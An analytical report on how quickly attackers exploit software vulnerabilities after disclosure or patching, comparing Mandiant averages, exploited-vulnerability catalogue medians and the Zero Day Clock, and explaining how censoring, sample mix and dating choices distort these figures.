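# The shrinking time from software vulnerability disclosure to a working exploit

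## The events between a software flaw and an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as read another customer's records or run commands on someone else's machine. Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes. When a vulnerability becomes public, attackers look for a reliable way to use it, while defenders try to install a corrected version of the program, called a patch, on every affected machine. Security companies have reported for some years that attackers need less and less time to work out an attack, and AI systems that read and write code now help both attackers and defenders.

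A vulnerability has at least half a dozen dates in its history, so any claim that attacks are getting faster depends on which two the claimant measures between.

### The life cycle of a vulnerability

A flaw in a 1990s mail server illustrates these events. The University of Washington distributed a server for IMAP, a protocol for reading email over a network, and its login code could not handle a very long username. On 2 March 1997, David Sacerdote of the firm Secure Networks described the flaw and supplied a correction in a message to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. About a month later, an advisory came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects and coordinates security reports. The first known script to automate the attack appeared on 1 May. Administrators still had to install the correction on each server, and enough servers went uncorrected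 that intruders kept getting in for a year or more.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) applied a life-cycle model to this case and two others. The model has seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (someone automates the attack, so unskilled people can carry it out) and death (hardly any vulnerable systems remain). Birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order.

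In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before sites reported break-ins, and the large rise in break-ins followed the release of an attack script rather than the disclosure of the flaw. The flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with common web servers, became public in February 1996. Break-ins did not rise much until August, two months after the first script appeared, and they continued until November 1998. These counts come from sites that chose to report to CERT/CC, so they are a better guide to when break-ins rose and fell than to how many there were.

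Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues (2009) quantified the vulnerability life cycle in *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*. They collected dates for more than 27,000 vulnerabilities from 1996 to 2008, each with a CVE record, the public catalogue entry that gives a vulnerability its standard identifier and a publication date. Their model has six events: creation, discovery, exploit availability, disclosure, patch availability and patch installation. They aligned the cases by disclosure date because that is when the public can first know about a vulnerability.

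Studies define "disclosure" differently. Frei and colleagues counted only a free, independent publication that included an expert's risk rating, while Arbaugh and colleagues considered a flaw disclosed even if the discoverer had told only the vendor. In the race between attackers and defenders, the disclosure that matters is the moment a vulnerability becomes public, which can be before or after the date on its CVE record. Disclosure can also be partial. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withhold the details until later. A patch can also reveal a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) treats a fix in public source code as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix.

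As Frei and colleagues point out, installation dates vary across users, some of whom update overnight and some never. For any one system, the patch gap is the time between when outsiders can first see a fix and when that system has it.

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts the possible orders of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have deployed the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. Six events have 720 possible orders, but a vendor must know of a flaw before fixing it, and a fix must exist before anyone can deploy it, which leaves 120. Two modelling assumptions reduce the number to 70. The first is that the vendor learns of the flaw no later than just after the public does, and the second is that the public learns of it no later than just after an exploit appears. The remaining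 histories range from the worst, in which attacks come first and the deployed fix comes last, to the best, in which everybody has the fix before the public learns of the flaw.

Sometimes a flaw becomes public before a patch is ready. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw known as Dirty Frag secret for five days so that they could prepare patches. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, others had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

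Dirty Frag was a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available. A flaw is an n-day once a patch exists but some machines still lack it. The IMAP flaw was an n-day as soon as it was disclosed, but it still caused damage.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day custom

Someone who finds a flaw can tell only the vendor and let the vendor decide whether to inform the public. The finder can also publish all the details immediately, which forces the vendor to hurry but leaves users unprotected until a patch is out. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, then publishes the details when a patch is out or a deadline passes.

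CERT/CC was early to set a fixed disclosure deadline. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported a rule that took effect that November, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions for unusual cases. Ninety days became the more common deadline, largely through Project Zero. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and Google Project Zero describes the results as poor, with many fixes taking more than six months and some never arriving. By July 2025, vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team reported under it. Deadlines still vary. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) lists 120 days for ZDI, another disclosure programme, and Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, mentions a maximum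 of 14 days for flaws reported to the Openwall security mailing lists.

A three-month disclosure deadline makes sense only if the flaw is likely to stay secret that long. This used to be a reasonable assumption. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. In November 2026 two large finders of vulnerabilities stopped relying on that assumption. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a fix, and would shorten the deadline itself to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. It cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting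 with reports made in January 2027. Both organisations argue that if one AI system can find a flaw, another party's system probably will too. Anthropic writes that it already sees more rediscovery, but gives no rate to compare with the 5.7%.

### A crash, an exploit and an attack

The IMAP flaw was a buffer overflow. A program sets aside some memory (the buffer) for input, and input longer than the buffer overwrites the memory next to it. Anyone who sends a server with this flaw several thousand letters as a username will probably crash it. That input is a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw but often does no more than crash the program.

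To do more than stop the program, an intruder has to make the surplus bytes land in the right place and redirect the program to instructions of the intruder's choosing. This has to work on a distant machine whose memory the intruder cannot inspect. A program or procedure that achieves this is an exploit. RAND (2017) describes exploits as letting their holders reach other parts of a system, run their own code, or act as an administrator. Some crashes cannot be used this way. Silvanovich gives the example of unexploitable null pointer crashes, in which the program tries to use an empty memory address and halts.

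Experts disagree about how large the step from proof of concept to exploit is. Frei and colleagues called it typically trivial for criminals and counted proofs of concept as exploits. Google Project Zero maintains that its published code almost always needs substantial further research before anyone could attack with it. The difference in targets probably explains most of the disagreement. An attacker could exploit phf by requesting a specially written web address, so a demonstration of the flaw was already an attack. Project Zero usually publishes one part of an exploit chain, and an attacker has to find or build the rest. A statistic that treats the first public proof of concept as the first exploit will give about the right date for flaws like phf, but too early a date for flaws that attackers have to chain together.

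Exploitation in the wild means observed use of a vulnerability against real targets, so it requires a victim or a sensor to detect it. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates "exploit public" from "attacks observed" and assumes no causal link between them, because an attacker can use a private exploit for months and a published exploit can go unused. Outsiders usually can't see when the first exploit is created, so they infer it from one of these two events.

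Confusing these events can badly distort a dataset. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) compiled exploitation dates from public sources, including the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogues kept by organisations such as the US agency CISA and the firm VulnCheck. They discovered that one of their data collectors had recorded every entry in Exploit-DB, an archive of public exploit code, as an observed attack. These entries supplied 2,225 of their 5,620 exploitation dates. After the correction, the number of vulnerabilities apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

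### Intervals as signed differences

Let D be the date of disclosure, P the date when a patch becomes available, X the date when exploit code becomes public, and E the date of the first exploitation in the wild. Three differences between these dates carry most of the argument about speed:

- E − P compares the first attack with the patch. A negative value means a zero-day.
- E − D compares the first attack with disclosure.
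- X − D compares public exploit code with disclosure.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a flaw in a file-transfer program to the vendor on 1 December 2025 and sets a 90-day deadline. The vendor misses the deadline, and the researcher publishes the details and working exploit code on 1 March 2026. Attackers first use the flaw on 5 March. The vendor releases a patch on 10 March, and one hospital installs it on 24 March.

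| Interval | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E − P | 5 March − 10 March | −5 days |
| E − D | 5 March − 1 March | +4 days |
| X − D | 1 March − 1 March | 0 days |

The attack came five days before the patch and four days after disclosure. Either figure can appear in a headline as the time-to-exploit. The term covers any interval from a stated start (patch, disclosure or CVE record) to a stated end (first attack or first exploit), and the value is negative if the end comes first. If the CVE record appeared on 3 March, an analyst who counts from that date gets +2 days. If a KEV catalogue listed the flaw on 12 March and the analyst treats that listing as the first attack, the interval from patch to attack changes from −5 to +2 days, and the flaw no longer counts as a zero-day in the statistics. The hospital's patch gap was 14 days, but attackers had been using the flaw for 19 days by the time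 it installed the patch.

Averages need the same caution. Suppose a second flaw has its first attack five days after its patch. The mean of E − P over the two is zero, which describes neither. A few attacks that start long before the patch can pull a mean below zero even when most come after it, which is worth remembering when the incident-response firm Mandiant reports a negative average. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy keep positive and negative cases apart for this reason. (They subtract the other way round, P − E, so their signs are the reverse of those above.)

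An interval of zero days can also mislead. In the invented case it is exact, because the details and code were published together. Often, though, a zero means only that two records have the same date, and either event may have come first. After setting aside bulk catalogue listings, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not tell which came first in 89 of the 455 remaining pairs of exploitation and patch dates.

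Some dates are missing. Of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities in the same data, 98% had a dated disclosure but only 15.7% had a dated patch. E − P, which shows whether a fix existed when the attacks began, is therefore much harder to compute than E − D, even though it is what a defender would ask about first. Other dates are missing because the events have not happened yet. Data on a vulnerability disclosed a month ago cannot include attacks that will begin later, so an average over recent cases leaves out the slow ones and is too short. This effect, called right-censoring, makes exploitation in the newest year of a series look faster than it will once the late attacks are counted.

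### What else takes time

In most technologies, years separate the discovery of a principle from its use, because someone has to run the drug trials or build and test the reactor, and better design can shorten those steps only so far. Writing an exploit may involve no such steps. An exploit is text, and for much software the attacker can run a copy of the target on an ordinary computer and test each idea in seconds. If that is all the work involves, more reasoning, whether from more experts or better AI, should directly shorten the time between learning of a flaw and exploiting it. Few fields offer as clear a test of whether reasoning alone determines how quickly knowledge is put to use.

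Silvanovich considers zero days between patch and exploitation a reasonable, though imperfect, model of what attackers can now do, because AI has made it so quick to work back from a patch to the flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Both can be true because they concern different intervals. Silvanovich's runs from the patch to an exploit that outsiders seldom see, while the public records cover the time from disclosure to an attack that somebody noticed and recorded. If the first interval has shrunk to hours and the second has not changed, something other than the reasoning needed to develop an exploit accounts for the remaining time before an attack.

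## Average time-to-exploit in incident investigators' data

The most quoted figures on the speed of attacks come from Mandiant and its owner, Google. Their analysts collect vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in the wild and average the time from patch to first attack, E − P. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019. Google estimates −7 days for 2025, which would put the average first attack a week before the patch.

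| Period | Average time-to-exploit | Exploited vulnerabilities studied | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | about 60% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit* gives the averages up to early 2021. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* has the 32-day and 5-day figures, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* has the two negative values.

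### What goes into each average

*Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), the earliest of these studies, covered 60 vulnerabilities from January 2018 to September 2019. It compared each patch date with the date of the first reported attack that had a specific date. Attackers had used 58% of the vulnerabilities before a patch existed, so the data included zero-days from the beginning. *Think Fast* gave no overall average. The 63-day average comes from Mandiant's later reports and may rest on a few more cases.

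Summaries of the series differ on where the interval starts. Rigby describes it as the time before or after public disclosure, while Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes it as the time before or after a patch, as in the original study. Metrick and colleagues found the patch came about nine days after disclosure on average, so counting from disclosure would add about nine days to their result. If the same gap held in 2025, an average of −7 days from the patch would be +2 days from disclosure.

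Mandiant also changed how it chose its cases. Metrick and colleagues included flaws of any age that attackers exploited in the period. One dated from 2010, and its first observed attack came in 2019. In a sample of 60, a single interval of about eight years adds nearly 50 days to the average, so that flaw accounts for most of the 63-day figure if it was included.

The later samples could not include such cases, because Mandiant chose vulnerabilities by year of disclosure. It published the 2021–22 study in September 2023, when no flaw in the sample had been public for more than 33 months. For the 2023 study, the limit was about 21 months. This right-censoring lowers the later averages regardless of how attackers behave. It probably affects the 2025 figure most, because *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), published that estimate when attackers had had only a few months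 to exploit flaws disclosed in late 2025.

The average counts each vulnerability once, by its first known attack, however many groups exploit it later. According to Help Net Security's account of M-Trends 2026, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began after the patches came out in late July. The average counts this flaw only as a zero-day, although prompt patching would have kept out the three later groups.

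### The 2023 study

The 2023 study is the best documented of the later ones. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's security forum, describes its design. Mandiant analyzed 138 vulnerabilities that became public in 2023 and that it had tracked as exploited in the wild. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The zero-day count excludes vulnerabilities in products that their makers no longer support, because those products would never receive a patch.

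Of the 41 n-days, attackers exploited 12% within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Only two went unexploited for more than six months.

The five-day average leaves out 15 of the 138 vulnerabilities because Mandiant judged their intervals abnormally long. Including them would raise the average to 47 days, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because those 15 flaws would need to have been exploited an average of about 390 days after the patch. Only two n-days were exploited more than six months after the patch, and none could have taken longer than 21 months.

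The sums do work if the 47 is missing a minus sign. The 15 omitted cases would then be mostly zero-days that attackers had used for over a year before the vendor patched them. The full average for 2023 would be −47 days, far below the −7 that Google estimates for 2025, and the series would no longer fall steadily. The missing sign is a guess, but with either sign, leaving out 15 vulnerabilities moved the average by at least 42 days, more than the 27-day drop from the previous study.

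Mandiant also compared the dates of attacks with the dates when exploit code became public, and found no consistent link. Where public code existed, attacks began after its release in 75% of cases and before it in 25%, prog.world reports. Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that had at least one public proof of concept or exploit.

Help Net Security's article on the 2023 study compares two flaws with public exploits. One, in the WooCommerce Payments plugin for WordPress online shops, let outsiders get past a login check. It was simple to exploit, and attackers used it in automated campaigns soon after exploit code appeared. The other, a buffer overflow in Fortinet's remote-access software, drew immediate attention and several exploits, but almost three months passed before the first known attack. An attacker had to defeat the device's memory protections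 and work through an unusual data-scrambling scheme. Mandiant concluded that the difficulty of exploitation and the value of the target predict timing better than publicity does.

The older study gives more weight to published code. Metrick and colleagues listed nine vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within two days of the release of a proof of concept or exploit. They thought such code probably speeds up attacks on flaws that don't require the victim to do something such as open a file. The WooCommerce Payments and Fortinet flaws both fit that description, so how easy an exploit is to use must matter as well.

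### How an average can fall when nobody works faster

An average over zero-days and n-days depends on how many there are of each. Suppose that attackers always exploit n-days 30 days after the patch, and always begin to use zero-days 20 days before it. If half of the exploited vulnerabilities are zero-days, the average is

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−20) = +5 days.

If the zero-day share rises to 70%, the average becomes

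0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−20) = −5 days.

The average has dropped by ten days and changed sign, even though the interval between each attack and its patch is the same as before. In general, the overall average is (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*, where *s* is the zero-day share, *a* is the average interval for n-days and *b* is the average for zero-days. In the invented example, *a* is 50 days greater than *b*, so each extra percentage point of zero-days lowers the overall average by half a day.

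Mandiant named the changing mix as one reason for the fall. SC Media's *zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* reports that Mandiant attributed the change both to more zero-day attacks and to better detection of them. Better detection could therefore lower the average even if the number of zero-day attacks stayed the same.

The change in mix probably explains only a small part of the drop to five days. Between 2021–22 and 2023, the zero-day share rose eight points, from 62% to 70%. If each point lowers the average by half a day, that rise accounts for roughly 4 of the 27 days by which the average fell. To account for all 27, the gap between zero-days and n-days would have to be about 340 days.

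For a zero-day, the size of the negative interval depends on how long attackers go unnoticed and how long the vendor then takes to produce a patch. If vendors became slower or attackers hid better, E − P would become more negative and the published average would fall. Readers would naturally mistake this slower defence for faster attacks. Kutscher reads −7 days as a sign that exploitation before a patch has become routine. That may be true, but the share of zero-days would show it more directly than the mean.

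### The timing of attacks on patched flaws

Mandiant responds to the objection about the mix of zero-days and n-days by saying that attacks on n-days have also become faster. It has published enough data to check this by comparing the n-day timings in the first study with those in the 2023 one.

Metrick and colleagues reported that attackers exploited 12% of the 60 vulnerabilities in the first week after the patch and another 15% later in the first month. The 60 include zero-days, and only 42% were n-days, so comparing these shares with the 2023 figures requires dividing them by 0.42 first.

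| First attack after the patch | N-days, 2018–19 | N-days, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 8% | 12% |
| Within a week | 29% | 29% |
| Within a month | 64% | 56% |

(The 8% stands for two flaws that attackers exploited within hours.)

On these figures, attackers were no faster in 2023 than they had been five years earlier. The original 12% and 27% can't be compared directly with the later 29% and 56% because the denominators differ, and that difference accounts for all of the apparent more-than-doubling of attacks in the first month. The samples are small, about 25 n-days against 41, so the eight-point difference at one month could easily be chance. Samples this small could also hide a modest speed-up, but they show no sign of a large one.

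Attackers were also exploiting patched flaws quickly between the two studies. Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too* describes attacks on RECON, a flaw in SAP's business software, within 72 hours of the patch in 2020. It also reports that first attacks in Mandiant's 2021–22 data were most likely to come in the first month, though a significant number came after more than six months.

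Far fewer first attacks came long after disclosure in 2023. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years at least 25% came more than six months after disclosure, compared with two of the 41 n-days in 2023. Losing such late cases lowers a mean considerably. If the 25% refers only to n-days and the late cases averaged 300 days, they would have made up about 9.5% of all exploited vulnerabilities in 2021–22 and added 28 or 29 days to the average. In 2023, two such cases out of 138 exploited vulnerabilities would have added about four days. The difference of about 24 days accounts for nearly all of the fall in the average from 32 days to 5.

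Some of the change must come from the later study's shorter observation period, though attackers may also have lost interest in old flaws or begun exploiting them sooner. A flaw disclosed in January 2021 and first exploited two years later could enter the 2021–22 study, but the same delay after a disclosure in 2023 would fall after the later study ended. A fair test would count only attacks within a fixed period after disclosure, say nine months, in both samples.

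A decline in attacks that used to come after six months makes no difference to an organisation that patches within one month. Its risk depends on the first few weeks, where the published distributions hardly differ.

### Few cases and uncertain dates

Organisations that hire a firm to investigate break-ins may face more capable attackers than most organisations do. This bias may affect some years' averages more than others. Mandiant (2026) bases the metrics in *M-Trends 2026* on its own investigations during 2025. The 2023 study probably drew on a wider pool, since its 97 zero-days match the number that *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave for all those Google had observed that year. Mandiant's earlier count of zero-days in 2022 combined its investigations with its own research and public reports. If the 2025 average of −7 days comes only from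 client investigations, it covers a narrower group of victims than the 2023 average of 5 days.

The attack dates are also imprecise. CPO Magazine notes that public reports often give only the month or quarter of a first attack, in which case Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date. For example, if a flaw was patched on 15 May 2023 and attacks were reported "in the second quarter", Mandiant would record 30 June and classify the flaw as an n-day, exploited 46 days after the patch. If the attacks really began on 1 April, it was a zero-day, exploited 44 days before the patch.

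Errors of this kind and undetected attacks both make exploitation look later than it was. Mandiant therefore calls its figures conservative, which is fair for any single year, but the trend across years may not be conservative because the error may shrink over time. CPO Magazine suggests that better detection tools may now be revealing early attacks that investigators would once have missed. The average would then fall even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

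### Google's counts for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) came out on 30 September and covers January to August. Its main results are counts of vulnerabilities, which avoid the problems with averages but do not measure time-to-exploit. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

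Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that attackers exploited 18 vulnerabilities in an average month of 2026, compared with 10.5 the year before, while the monthly average for zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. August had 22 zero-days, so the other seven months averaged about nine, not far above the 2025 average. By subtraction, exploited n-days (flaws that already had patches) nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to 7, and the zero-day share fell from about 76% to 61%.

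With the invented intervals from the earlier example (+30 days for n-days, −20 for zero-days), this change of mix would raise the average time-to-exploit from −8 days to about −0.5. Attackers would appear to have slowed down in a year when they were exploiting far more patched flaws. Readers will need to know the zero-day share to interpret any Mandiant average for 2026.

Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to the rapid use of n-days. They think attackers may now find it easier to have AI tools compare software versions, patches and proof-of-concept code than to look for new zero-days. The counts fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that disclosures doubled during the year, which would give attackers more known flaws to exploit even if each exploit took as long as before. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on the delay between patch and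 attack for the additional n-days.

The study does describe the timing of one case, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Hacktron AI, an automated research agent, found the flaw. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days. That is fast but well within the older range, since attackers exploited 29% of n-days within a week in both 2018–19 and 2023. The number of groups that exploited the flaw within a week stands out more, but a statistic based on first attacks does not include later ones.

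Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine from a distance, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others. It thinks this largely reflects researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure, and it warns that public data undercount AI discoveries. Disclosures of high-risk flaws of all origins rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but still made up only 3% of the total, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

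Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator but does not call them a trend. Kutscher was similarly cautious about 2025, writing that Mandiant did not regard it as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Average time-to-exploit was lowest that year, when Mandiant's investigators saw AI as a secondary factor.

### Microsoft's figure of under 24 hours

Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report gives a much shorter time. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) describes this figure inconsistently, as both the median time from a vulnerability's discovery to its weaponization and the median time from discovery to active exploitation. These are different measures because a vulnerability is weaponized once a working exploit exists, but is actively exploited only when an attack occurs.

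The starting point is also unclear. Half of a broad sample of flaws could come under attack within a day of discovery only if, in many cases, the attackers found the flaws themselves or the discoverers published almost at once, which coordinated disclosure rules out. "Discovery" may be used loosely here to mean disclosure.

Blake also quotes Microsoft as finding that exploitation sometimes comes down to "simply writing a prompt". That describes making an exploit, so it seems more likely that the 24 hours refers to weaponization. The figure would then be evidence of how quickly someone can build an exploit. It would also have different start and end points from Mandiant's −7 days, which is a mean rather than a median.

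## What catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities show

Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities offer another way to time attacks. An analyst subtracts the publication date of the CVE record from the date when a catalogue first records exploitation, which gives a version of E − D. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because CISA's catalogue is free and VulnCheck has a free tier. The method works for thousands of flaws, compared with the 60 to 246 in each Mandiant study, but the published medians range from zero to 771 days. Both extremes are in the Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, part of a website that tracks the interval year by year.

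### Which flaws go into the median

VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), while CISA, whose list serves US federal agencies, added 245. About 29% of VulnCheck's additions had evidence of exploitation by the day their CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. That share fell back to 23.4% among the 495 additions covered by the company's next review, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Although the lower share suggests slower attacks, the median time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests the opposite.

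The security company Rapid7 (2026) used CISA's catalogue instead and found that the median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5 over the same period. Rapid7 must have counted almost entirely recent flaws, because a few listings of ten-year-old flaws would have made the mean much higher. *ThreatLens* (2026), which describes a system for ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, reports a median of 639 days for the same catalogue.

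Medians of 5 and 80 days can both be right, depending on whether old flaws are counted. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws in the same half-year. Five are new and are first attacked 0, 1, 5, 20 and 80 days after the CVE record. The other four are old and are first attacked after 300, 700, 1,500 and 3,000 days. The median is 5 days for the new flaws and 80 days for all nine. An administrator deciding how quickly to install this week's patches needs the 5-day figure, while the 80-day figure is more useful for deciding whether an old, unpatched machine is still at risk.

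| Source | Flaws counted | Start | End | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | All added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the period, of any age | CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025), 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Recent flaws in CISA's catalogue | Publication | CISA listing | 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 days (2025) |
| *ThreatLens* | Flaws in CISA's catalogue, old and new | Publication | CISA listing | 639 days |
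| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE identifier | Publication | First sign of exploitation | 771 days (2018), 0 days (2025 and 2026) |
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | CVE record | CISA listing | 2–5 days (every year, 2022–26) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Flaws from several catalogues, exploited after disclosure | Disclosure | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 298 days |

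A small increase in quickly exploited flaws could produce VulnCheck's fall in the median from 120 to 80 days, because very few flaws lie near the median. Garrity also groups exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVE records appeared. For the first half of 2026, about 200 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If both halves of 2025 had about 194, then about 388 of that year's 884 additions came within 31 days. The median addition, roughly the 442nd, came at 120 days, so only about 54 flaws lie between day 31 and day 120. If those are evenly spread, about 24 more early cases, or 3% of the year's additions, would bring the median down to 80 days.

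A change in who supplies the evidence could have that effect. VulnCheck began using data from the security firm CrowdSec in 2025, and CrowdSec was the first to report 64 of the 495 flaws in early 2026. Patchstack, which assigns CVE records to flaws in WordPress plugins, was the first to report another 70. Garrity writes that vulnerabilities are reaching the catalogue much faster overall, but that early exploitation is holding steady. The count within 31 days is a better guide to how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, because adding old flaws to the catalogue cannot change it.

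The share of flaws exploited by the day their CVE record was published also depends on how companies disclose them. Garrity notes that not all of these cases are zero-days, and that makers of operating systems often disclose exploitation in the same advisory as the flaw. VulnCheck issued the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and for 34 of the 495 in early 2026. If it issued a record because someone had already seen attacks, the flaw counts as exploited by that day. Such cases could account for up to 9 of the 29 percentage points in 2025 and 7 of the 23 in early 2026.

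### The Zero Day Clock

The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a site created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. More than a hundred people have signed the site's call to action, including Heather Adkins of Google and the security writer Bruce Schneier. Garrity also signed, commenting that exploitation continues to accelerate, although VulnCheck's review of 2025 described the timing of exploitation that year as highly consistent with 2024.

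The Zero Day Clock measures the time from a flaw's appearance in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database built on CVE records, to the first sign of exploitation in CISA's or VulnCheck's data. It groups the flaws by the year in their CVE identifier. The numbers in brackets below are each share multiplied by the number of flaws.

| Year of CVE identifier | Exploited flaws | Median (days) | Exploited by the day of publication |
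|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% (about 52) |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% (about 65) |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% (about 83) |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% (about 151) |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% (about 153) |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% (about 212) |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% (about 298) |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% (about 261) |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% (about 30) |

About nine-tenths of the decline comes between the 2018 and 2021 groups. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so AI is very unlikely to have caused most of the decline, contrary to what the Tom's Hardware headline implies. Two faults in the data could produce much of the decline even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

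#### Recent flaws have had less time to be attacked

Right-censoring makes the most recently disclosed flaws appear to be exploited faster. Suppose that first attacks are always spread evenly over the four years after disclosure. An analyst who studies a group of flaws four years after disclosure sees every first attack and finds a median delay of two years. If the group was disclosed only six months ago, the analyst sees just the first attacks so far and finds a median of three months.

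| Time since disclosure | Share of eventual attacks seen | Median wait among those seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 1 year |
| 1 year | 25% | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 3 months |

An even spread can't produce a median of zero, but a slightly more realistic pattern can. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 flaws: 25 by the day of publication, which is close to VulnCheck's usual share, and the other 75 at an even rate over the next four years. After six months, they have exploited only about nine of the 75, so about 74% of the known cases were exploited by the day of publication and the median time to exploitation is zero. The median stays at zero until the flaws are 16 months old, and after four years it is 16 months.

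The Zero Day Clock table dates from about May 2026, when the flaws published in 2025 had been public for four to sixteen months. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 resemble the invented case. The share exploited by the day of publication rose from 48% to 54%, but the number fell from about 298 to about 261. The share rose only because the number exploited later fell even more, from about 322 to 222, and many attacks on the 2025 flaws had yet to happen. The 2026 group contains just 44 flaws, none more than a few months old.

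#### The catalogues opened after the early attacks

In the oldest groups, by contrast, the intervals are too long. CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 and, by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's count, listed 287 flaws that day. If attackers first used a flaw a week after the 1 July 2018 date on its CVE record, but the only available date of exploitation is the catalogue's opening day, the flaw appears to have gone unexploited for 1,221 days.

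If every exploitation were dated to that opening day, flaws published in the middle of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 would have intervals of 1,221, 856, 490 and 125 days. The Zero Day Clock medians for those years are 771, 485, 231 and 68 days, which are about half to two-thirds as long and fall similarly. The match is rough, and VulnCheck has earlier evidence for many of these flaws. Still, a late start to record-keeping could account for most of the decline before 2022.

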